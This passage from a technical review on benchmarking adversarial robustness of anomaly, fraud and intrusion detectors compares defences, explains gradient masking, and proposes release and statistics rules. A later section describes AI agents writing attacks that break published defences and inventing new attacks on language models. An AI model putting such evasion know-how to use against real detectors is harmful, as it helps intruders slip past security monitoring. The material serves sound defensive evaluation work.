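| Rounding | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Distillation | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Combination | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Five defences each rank first under at least one attack, so a paper that ran only one or two attacks could have recommended almost any of them. Gradient regularisation would rank first in a noise test like ARTA's because it has the best accuracy under random changes, but it ties for the worst accuracy under the most damaging attack.

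Distillation is a clear case of gradient masking. Its accuracy is 0.88 under PGD but 0.57 under random changes of the same size. PGD could have made those same changes, but the gradients did not lead it to them. The cause is probably the vanishing gradient already seen in detectors with a sigmoid output, because a distilled network also produces very large raw outputs. The attack then barely moves the input, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM stays at 0.88 from ε = 0.03 to ε = 0.30. C&W, which Carlini and Wagner designed partly to break distillation, lowers accuracy to 0.32. Pozdnyakov and colleagues call distillation a gradient-masking technique but still describe the results as good protection against FGSM and PGD.

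An accuracy of 0.32 is poor. If the test set has the same make-up as the full data, about 30% of its time steps are normal, so a model that labelled every step "normal" would score about 0.30.

Rounding has the opposite pattern, with an accuracy of 0.37 under FGSM but 0.82 under C&W. C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and rounding probably removes changes that small. FGSM moves every reading by the full ε, which is more likely to change the rounded value.

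Pozdnyakov and colleagues recommend the combination because it protects well on average and hardly affects clean accuracy. Its average of 0.69 matches the autoencoder's, but an attacker who knows the defence will choose PGD, which lowers the combination's accuracy to 0.48, while the autoencoder's lowest result is 0.63. The combination's accuracy under PGD is already down to 0.54 at ε = 0.06, a fifth of the largest budget, although they say it fails only against PGD with large ε. At ε = 0.015 it is the best of the six defences, with a lowest accuracy of 0.83 compared with 0.77 for adversarial training. At ε = 0.03 it falls behind adversarial training, with 0.66 compared with 0.77.

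The results are similar on the other two networks. At ε = 0.15, the lowest accuracy with adversarial training is 0.75 on both. With the autoencoder, it is 0.67 on the recurrent network and 0.66 on the convolutional one. With the combination, it is 0.45 and 0.48, respectively.

Even these lowest figures are upper bounds. They come from the worst single attack rather than the worst result for each window, and some of the attacks look weak. PGD does less damage than FGSM to the autoencoder on all three networks, although it could have found the same changes. An attack designed for the autoencoder might lower its accuracy further.

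Two entries are probably mistakes. The MLP's accuracy under PGD, rounded, is 0.53 at ε = 0.09, 0.74 at 0.12 and 0.38 at 0.15. True accuracy never rises with ε, so 0.74 can't be right. Swapping the digits gives 0.47, which fits between its neighbours and is close to the 0.46 for FGSM. The undefended MLP also has identical results under DeepFool and C&W at all 11 values of ε in the table, though the results for these attacks differ on the other two networks, so one row may be a copy of the other. Publishing the outcome for every window would let readers check both.

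### Equal effort in tuning

Pozdnyakov and colleagues chose the settings for every defence on the convolutional network, because it was the fastest, and then used them on all three networks. This saves time but may disadvantage a defence that needs different settings on the other two. They show results for four versions of adversarial training, two of the autoencoder, seven of rounding and two of the combination. They report that tuning made little difference to regularisation or distillation.

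They also designed the combination themselves, after seeing how the separate defences performed. It uses FGSM training with a fixed ε and 256 levels, while the separate entries use PGD training with varied ε and 32 levels. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of combining the defences from the effect of changing the settings. PGD training with 256 levels would be an obvious addition.

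Giving each defence the same number of hours is different from giving each the same number of settings, because adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training. Mirzaei and colleagues report 95 hours for COBRA on MVTec AD with adversarial training and 9 without, so a budget of 95 hours would cover one setting with it and ten without. It is probably fairer to allow each defence the same number of settings and publish the hours each one used. The evaluator should use attacks on validation data to choose a setting, then run the test once.

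### Training ε and the cost in clean performance

The ε used in training is a setting of the defence, like its learning rate, while the ε used in testing describes the attacker. Nafez and colleagues show the difference in a FrameShield experiment on ShanghaiTech with full frame labels, where they varied the training ε and kept the test ε at 0.5/255. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training ε | Clean | Attacked at 0.5/255 |
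|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.3/255 | 96.2 | 82.8 |
| 0.5/255 | 95.4 | 90.1 |
| 1/255 | 68.1 | 26.1 |
| 2/255 | 63.4 | 23.9 |

Doubling FrameShield's training ε from 0.5/255 to 1/255 made training unstable and removed most of the robustness, whereas raising PatchGuard's ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered its clean AUROC on MVTec AD only from 90.1% to 88.1%. A rule that every defence must train at the test ε would therefore suit PatchGuard better than FrameShield. The benchmark should fix the test ε, let each team choose its training ε, and report both.

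A benchmark should also report the clean score beside every robust score. Adversarial training lowered clean AUROC by 6.1 points for COBRA and 6.6 for PatchGuard on MVTec AD, and by 7.9 for FrameShield on ShanghaiTech. The gap is wider against the best ordinary detector, ReContrast, which reaches 99.5% on clean MVTec AD images, ten points above COBRA.

AUROC also understates that loss. To catch 95% of the defects in MVTec AD, COBRA has to flag 18.5% of sound parts without an attack and 36.8% with one. Few factories would accept so many false alarms, so COBRA's robustness has little practical value at that detection rate.

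A defence can offer several compromises between clean and robust performance. With TRADES, a loss that gives separate weight to accuracy and stability, FrameShield's AUROC on ShanghaiTech was 93.2% on clean data and 78.9% under attack. With its usual loss, the clean figure was lower, at 89.5%, but the figure under attack was higher, at 87.1%. A benchmark can plot clean against robust performance for all of a defence's settings. Readers can then rule out a defence only if a rival does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

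The right compromise depends on how often attacks occur. On the plant data, the undefended convolutional network has an accuracy of 0.90 on clean windows and 0.31 under the worst attack at ε = 0.15. With adversarial training, the figures are 0.77 and 0.75. If an attacker alters a share q of the windows, the expected accuracies are

undefended: 0.90(1 − q) + 0.31q

adversarial training: 0.77(1 − q) + 0.75q

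Adversarial training gives the higher accuracy only when q exceeds 0.13/0.57, or 23%. Few plants face attacks that often. But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an error that hides sabotage may do far more harm than a mistaken diagnosis on an ordinary day. An operator should weight the errors by the harm they cause before deciding.

### How large a difference has to be

Random choices in training affect the results, so a benchmark should train each detector with several seeds. Mirzaei and colleagues ran COBRA five times, and its AUROC under attack on VisA had a standard deviation of 1.17 points. If a rival had the same spread, the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages would extend by

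t · s · √(2/n)

on each side, where s is the standard deviation, n the number of seeds, and t a multiplier that depends on n. This is about 1.7 points with five seeds and 2.7 with three. Smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Mirzaei and colleagues give this spread only for COBRA, and Nafez and colleagues give it only for FrameShield, so readers can't calculate the interval for any comparison with a rival. Each rival needs as many seeds as the new method.

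The benchmark can estimate the uncertainty due to the limited number of test inputs, which varying the seeds doesn't account for, by resampling the test set many times and measuring how much the difference between the two detectors' scores varies. Both detectors should be scored on the same resampled inputs, because some inputs are harder for every detector. Their results can still be paired by original input, even though the attack will alter that input differently for each detector.

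For time series, the resampling should use whole runs or events. Suppose the test set is a fifth of the extended Tennessee Eastman data (560 runs, 1.12 million time steps) and a detector has an accuracy of 0.69. Treating every step as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.001. If the steps in each run tended to be right or wrong together, the interval could be as wide as ±0.04. On the MLP, the averages for the combination and the autoencoder differ by 0.007, which is significant under the first assumption but negligible under the second.

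Two defences can also be compared category by category within a dataset. On clean MVTec AD images, COBRA's average AUROC is one point above PatchGuard's. COBRA scores higher in ten of the 15 categories, lower in four and the same in one. PatchGuard is more than 23 points ahead on carpets and pills, while COBRA is 19 points ahead on screws. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −5 to +7 points, so these results don't show which is better.

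The difference between COBRA and ZARND, an earlier robust detector that uses features from an adversarially trained network, is much clearer. Under the same PGD attack, COBRA scored higher in all 15 categories. If the two were equally good, the probability that one of them would score higher in every category would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 0.00006. COBRA's suspicious result on carpets doesn't affect this conclusion, since scoring higher in 14 of the 15 would still be very unlikely by chance.

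The same calculation applies to rankings across datasets. If one defence beats another on all five datasets in the minimal set, the result still falls just short of significance at the 5% level, as with the card frauds, so the test needs a sixth dataset.

Ranks also don't show how large each difference is. Under attack, COBRA beat ZARND on each of ten image datasets, by an average of about 26 points. The lead was between 4 and 7 points on four datasets, all with small images, and between 27 and 49 points on the other six. Someone who works with small images would learn more from the four small-image results than from the average or the rank.

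Testing many pairs of defences makes a false finding more likely. Six defences form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The benchmark should specify its main comparison, including the attack budget and the score, before anyone runs the test. For the remaining pairs, it can divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a p-value threshold of 0.0033 for 15 pairs.

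## Releasing the benchmark and keeping it valid

Other researchers can check a benchmark's results only if they can run it, and published research code often doesn't run. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a test for AI agents, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that proposed defences for image classifiers and came with code. They could run the defences from only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and Carlini and colleagues stress that they don't consider these papers wrong. But if a defence doesn't run, nobody can check its published robust score against new attacks.

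### What to release

A team needs the files below to reproduce the numbers. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs.

| Item | What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The exact version, with a checksum for each file | Another team uses different data under the same name |
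| Split | The row, run or image numbers in each set | Near-copies of test inputs end up in training |
| Preprocessing | Means, standard deviations and category lists from the training data | The same ε allows a different change |
| Detectors | Trained weights for every seed, with checksums | Retraining produces a slightly different detector |
| Thresholds | The value for each trained detector, and the normal inputs that set it | Detection rates refer to different false-positive rates |
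| Attacks | Code, random seeds and all settings, including defaults | A library's default makes the attack weaker |
| Software | Exact library versions, preferably in a container | The code stops running |
| Altered inputs | The values exactly as the detector received them | Nobody can check their size or validity |
| Results for each input | The score before and after every attack | Nobody can calculate the worst case per input |

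*FraudBench* covers much of this list. Zeng and colleagues save one split per seed and reuse it for every model, attack and defence. They use a checksum of the weights to confirm that every protocol was run against the same trained network. For each run, they log the settings, the scores, the run time and which validity rules the altered records broke. Readers can recompute the published averages from these logs. But each run has only one row, which doesn't show which frauds got past the detector, so readers can't use the logs to find the worst case across two attacks for each payment.

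### What saved altered inputs can test

Anyone with the saved altered inputs and the original detector can reproduce a table of results and check that each change stays within ε and that each record obeys the validity rules.

The saved inputs are a poor test of a new detector because the attack optimized them against a different model. At ε = 0.5, for example, Zaro's convolutional network had a detection rate over three times as high when PGD used a substitute network as when PGD attacked it directly. A new detector that misses many of the saved inputs isn't robust, but one that catches them all still needs testing with new attacks run against it.

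Saved inputs can even favour the less robust model. Croce and colleagues found that images altered to fool undefended classifiers also fool robust ones, but images altered to fool robust classifiers seldom fool undefended ones. If the same holds for detectors, inputs saved from an attack on an adversarially trained detector would make an undefended one look robust.

### The same algorithm can raise different alarms

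Two runs of a detector can flag different inputs as anomalies even when the data and settings are the same. In *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks*, Ahmed and Neamtiu (2024) measured how often this happens by running 68,190 experiments on 55 datasets, using four common algorithms from scikit-learn, R and MATLAB. They treat this inconsistency as a security weakness because an attacker could try again after the detector restarts.

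The table shows the average share of correct decisions that became wrong in a single rerun. "New false alarms" are normal inputs that the earlier run had accepted, and "new misses" are anomalies that it had caught. The steadier settings are those that produced the fewest changes on each dataset.

| Implementation | New false alarms, default | New misses, default | New false alarms, steadier | New misses, steadier |
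|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, scikit-learn | 2.9% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Isolation forest, MATLAB | 1.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Robust covariance, scikit-learn | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Robust covariance, MATLAB | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| One-class SVM, MATLAB | 13.8% | 17.0% | 2.8% | 3.7% |

The decisions of scikit-learn's isolation forest changed between reruns on all but one of the 55 datasets. On the worst dataset, 70% of the anomalies went undetected in at least one of 50 reruns.

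An isolation forest builds each tree from a random sample of the data, so averaging over more trees makes its scores steadier. On one dataset, increasing the number of trees from 50 to 500 cut the average number of changed decisions from 11.3 to 2.8, but the run time grew in proportion. Across all datasets, settings that halved the run time raised new false alarms from 2.9% to 6.3% and new misses from 4.4% to 5.7%. A detector that never raises an alarm is perfectly steady, so steadier settings don't necessarily detect more.

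Switching toolkits can change a detector's results more than rerunning it in the same toolkit. When Ahmed and Neamtiu moved the isolation forest from scikit-learn to R, it missed an average of 17.6% of the anomalies it had caught. The one-class SVM lost more than 80% when they moved it from scikit-learn to MATLAB. Much of that loss may come from the threshold, because the toolkits flag different shares of inputs by default. The results for the local outlier factor algorithm (LOF) support this explanation. Ahmed and Neamtiu gave it the same threshold in every toolkit, and on average at most 0.4% of its correct decisions changed. A benchmark that sets every threshold from the same false-positive rate should avoid most of this problem.

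*Anomalous Anomaly Detection* similarly found that 10 of 12 pairs of implementations gave inconsistent results across 73 datasets. *DeAnomalyzer* (2023) presents a tool that reduces differences in results between runs and between toolkits without access to the toolkits' internal code.

In an adversarial benchmark, this randomness can look like evasion. If the evaluator retrains scikit-learn's isolation forest between the clean test and the attacked one, about 4.4% of the detected anomalies will seem to have evaded it even if the attack did nothing. The evaluator should save each trained detector and use it for both tests. Fixing the random seed is not always enough, because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, and small differences can grow as a neural network trains.

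### Which models RobustBench admits

Some defences make standard attacks fail without making the model robust. *RobustBench* has three rules meant to keep such defences off its leaderboard. The last column below shows how the rules apply to detectors.

| Rule | Reason | Detectors it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model's gradients are not zero in general | Gradient attacks fail, and workarounds such as BPDA are hard to standardise | Tree ensembles, and detectors that round their inputs |
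| The same input always gives the same output | Randomness makes gradients noisy, and a decision can change between runs | Detectors that add random noise or random image shifts |
| The model runs no optimisation loop when it scores an input | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive | Detectors that search for the closest normal input a generative model can produce |

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer dependable scores for some defences to inflated scores for all. They plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests become available.

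A fraud benchmark couldn't adopt the gradient rule unchanged, because the rule would exclude boosted trees such as XGBoost, which are common in fraud detection. It could instead require the suite to include an attack suited to the model, such as a threshold-aware search for trees. It could also rank randomised detectors separately, with the evaluator scoring each altered input many times.

A new entry on *RobustBench* also needs a public paper and the model's weights, which the developers may share privately with the maintainers. The maintainers run the standard attacks themselves. They can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it later.

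### Correcting entries after publication

Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy found so far. One defence's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square, a black-box attack, had succeeded on many images where the white-box attacks had failed, which suggests misleading gradients. They ran Square with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

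AutoAttack now warns when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks. A detector benchmark could use the same rule. It would have flagged both of Zaro's neural networks, where the black-box search did more damage than white-box PGD.

Outside submissions work best as an addition to standard tests. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside submissions and received too few to stay up to date. *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that *RobustBench* lists no undefended models for comparison. A detector benchmark should include the undefended version of every entry, so readers can see how much the defence reduces performance on clean data.

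### Hidden test sets

Researchers can unintentionally tune a detector to a public test set. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, Demetriou, Becker and Hailes (2022) try to prevent this with a benchmark called Aftershock. It has ten tasks, including versions of Tennessee Eastman, SWaT and CIC-IDS2017. Researchers train a detector on public data and submit it in a container. The organisers then run the detector on hidden test data, using machines with no network connection, and publish the scores.

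Most of the hidden data come from datasets that anyone can obtain. Demetriou and colleagues therefore apply random geometric transformations, the same for all the records in a task, so that a model trained on the original data won't work. They acknowledge that someone might still infer the original records.

Aftershock has no attacker, and parts of its design would make an adversarial test harder. A container that returns only scores allows only black-box attacks, which rules out PGD because it needs the detector's weights. Aftershock also lets researchers have their programs deleted after the test, which would prevent anyone from trying a better attack on them later. If the transformation mixes features, it hides their meaning, as PCA does in the card-fraud data. The organisers could attack the original features and transform the results, but participants couldn't build a defence that uses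 the plant's physics.

### Overfitting, versions and retirement

Researchers can tune a defence to a known set of attacks even when the data are hidden. For example, one of the chemical-plant networks resisted FGSM only when ε was close to the value used in its training. Maintainers can guard against this by keeping one attack and one budget secret until the next version.

Attacks can also overfit. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers had repeatedly tested new attacks on the same two defended models. On one of them, the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, too little to show which would work better elsewhere.

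Maintainers should assign a new version number whenever they change the data, the validity rules or the attacks, and show it beside each score. When they add an attack, they should run it on all the saved detectors, because older entries would otherwise keep scores from an easier test. If they correct labels or remove duplicates, they should rescore every entry and start a new table, because differences between the old and new scores may come from the change in the data.

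Maintainers should remove a dataset from the main ranking when it no longer separates the detectors, for instance when the best entries have differed by less than their uncertainty for two versions in a row. They should also remove it if someone finds a leak or labelling errors that can't be repaired. The old files should remain available so that anyone can reproduce earlier results.

### Re-testing with AI agents

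Adaptive attacks used to require an expert to study each defence and write an attack for it. Carlini and colleagues gave this job to AI agents. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, then works through four steps:

1. It writes a program that runs the model on an image.
2. It makes this program differentiable, so that it can compute gradients.
3. It tries FGSM to check that the gradients are useful.
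4. It extends FGSM to an attack with many steps.

The attack counts as a success if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. In the final conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that a group of agents broke 37% of the defences taken from real research code and 87% of a second set, which contains simplified versions of known defences from a Google self-study course. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences.

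Much of the difficulty came from messy code. In the first version of the study, the most successful agent completed the first step for only 31 of 51 real implementations, and no agent broke any of the 16 implementations that used an old version of the TensorFlow library. Releasing well-organised files therefore also makes later attacks easier. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much better at programming, so these success rates probably understate what agents can do now.

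*Claudini* (2026) used agents to invent attack algorithms for language models rather than adapt known ones. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that a defence should, at a minimum, withstand this kind of automated search.

The cost is low enough for regular re-testing. Model fees in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. At the higher price, testing eight detectors on six datasets would cost about $180, plus computing time.

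Maintainers can easily verify a successful attack by running the altered inputs through the saved detector and checking the size and validity of the changes. Failed attempts are much less informative, because the agent may have struggled with the software and never properly tested the defence. Maintainers should publish the number of failed attempts and where each one stopped, but shouldn't count them as proof of robustness.

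### What a full grid costs

A benchmark with six datasets, eight detectors, four attacks, five budgets and five seeds needs

6 × 8 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 4,800 attack runs.

It needs only 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 trained detectors, because each one can face all 20 combinations of attack and budget. The total time is therefore

240 × (time to train a detector) + 4,800 × (time for an attack run).

Attack times vary widely. When Zeng and colleagues tested Square, run times ranged from 8.1 for a neural network on card fraud to 783.2 for an ensemble on online fraud. They don't state the unit, but if it is seconds, the average run took almost five minutes, and 4,800 runs of that length would take about 16 days on one machine.

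Zeng and colleagues left HopSkipJump out of their model rankings because running it in full would have taken too much computation, yet it was the attack that reduced XGBoost to chance on the card-fraud data. It is safer to decide what to cut before seeing any results, and to keep every attack at the main budget.

Once an attack has hidden an anomaly, the benchmark can skip that anomaly in the remaining attacks and at larger budgets, because it already counts as an evasion. This saves time without changing the detection rate at a fixed threshold. AutoAttack does the same across its four attacks. With this shortcut, the benchmark can't report separate results for each attack, and the shortcut doesn't work for AUROC.

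The next table cuts whole runs, one step after another. It assumes that training takes two hours and an attack run takes 15 minutes.

| Step | Trained detectors | Attack runs | Hours | What the benchmark loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 240 | 4,800 | 1,680 | Nothing |
| At the four secondary budgets, run only the strongest attack | 240 | 1,920 | 960 | Scores at those budgets may be too high |
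| At those budgets, use two seeds | 240 | 1,344 | 816 | A reliable estimate of the uncertainty there |
| Drop three detectors that fail a first attack | 168 | 858 | 551 | Exact scores for detectors that can't rank near the top |

The last step starts by running one attack with one seed against every detector. If three of the eight detectors fail on all six datasets, there is little reason to test them further, because more attacks could only lower their scores.

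Attacking a random sample of 1,000 anomalies per dataset would shorten each run further. A detection rate of 50% would then have a 95% interval of about ±3 points, which is too wide to distinguish detectors with similar rates.

The datasets and the seeds at the main budget should be the last things cut from the benchmark, because small differences between detectors are hard to confirm even with five seeds and six datasets.

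These priorities change when training is slow. If every detector took as long as COBRA's 95 hours on MVTec AD, training alone would take 22,800 hours, and cutting attack runs would hardly help. The builder would have to test fewer detectors or use fewer seeds.

### A specification for a small benchmark

The benchmark specified below tests network intrusion detectors, and one team could run it. It uses many of Zaro's settings but adds a rule that keeps the intrusion working. It requires 20 trained detectors and 92 attack runs, plus an exact search for the tree models.

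| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0 |
| Question | Does adversarial training help a convolutional network detect altered intrusions? |
| Attacker | Wants an intrusion to pass as benign; controls the size and timing of the packets they send; has a private copy of the detector |
| Data | Corrected CIC-IDS2017, cleaned to 1,715,197 flows with 82 features |
| Split | Earliest 70% of each attack family and of benign traffic for training, the rest for testing; each session on one side only |
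| Test inputs | 1,000 flows from each of four families (denial of service from one machine, the same from many machines, port scans, password guessing) and 20,000 unaltered benign flows |
| Detectors | Random forest, XGBoost, and a convolutional network with and without adversarial training; five seeds each |
| Threshold | 99th percentile of the scores of 20,000 other benign flows from the training period, fixed before any attack |
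| Attack budget | L∞ on standardised, log-scaled features; main ε of 0.2, which can multiply a typical feature by 1.9; also 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Mutability mask | 42 features, listed by name with the factor that each ε allows |
| Validity rules | Whole-number counts; totals, averages and rates that agree; packet counts, sizes and durations that never fall, so that the intrusion still works |
| Attacks on the networks | PGD on the raw score with 200 steps and five restarts; Square |
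| Attacks on the tree models | Threshold-aware search; Square; exact search on 200 flows per family with one seed |
| Checks | Random changes for every seed; for one seed, a longer search and an attack with no ε, mask or validity rules |
| Main score | Share of altered flows detected at ε = 0.2, using the worst result for each flow and averaging the four families equally |
| Other scores | Clean detection rate, measured false-positive rate, results by family, and detection at each ε |
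| Main comparison | The two convolutional networks on the same flows, with a 95% interval that covers both seeds and sessions |
| Attack runs | 40 at the main ε; 24 at the other three, using the stronger attack and two seeds; 28 for the checks |
| Released files | Everything in the release table above, after a check of the data licence |
| New entries | Deterministic output, weights supplied to the maintainers, and a suitable attack in the suite |
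| Updates | Once a year, with new attacks from outside researchers and AI agents; the lowest verified score replaces the old one |
| Retirement | When the leading detectors differ by less than their uncertainty in two successive versions, or when someone finds an error that the maintainers can't repair |
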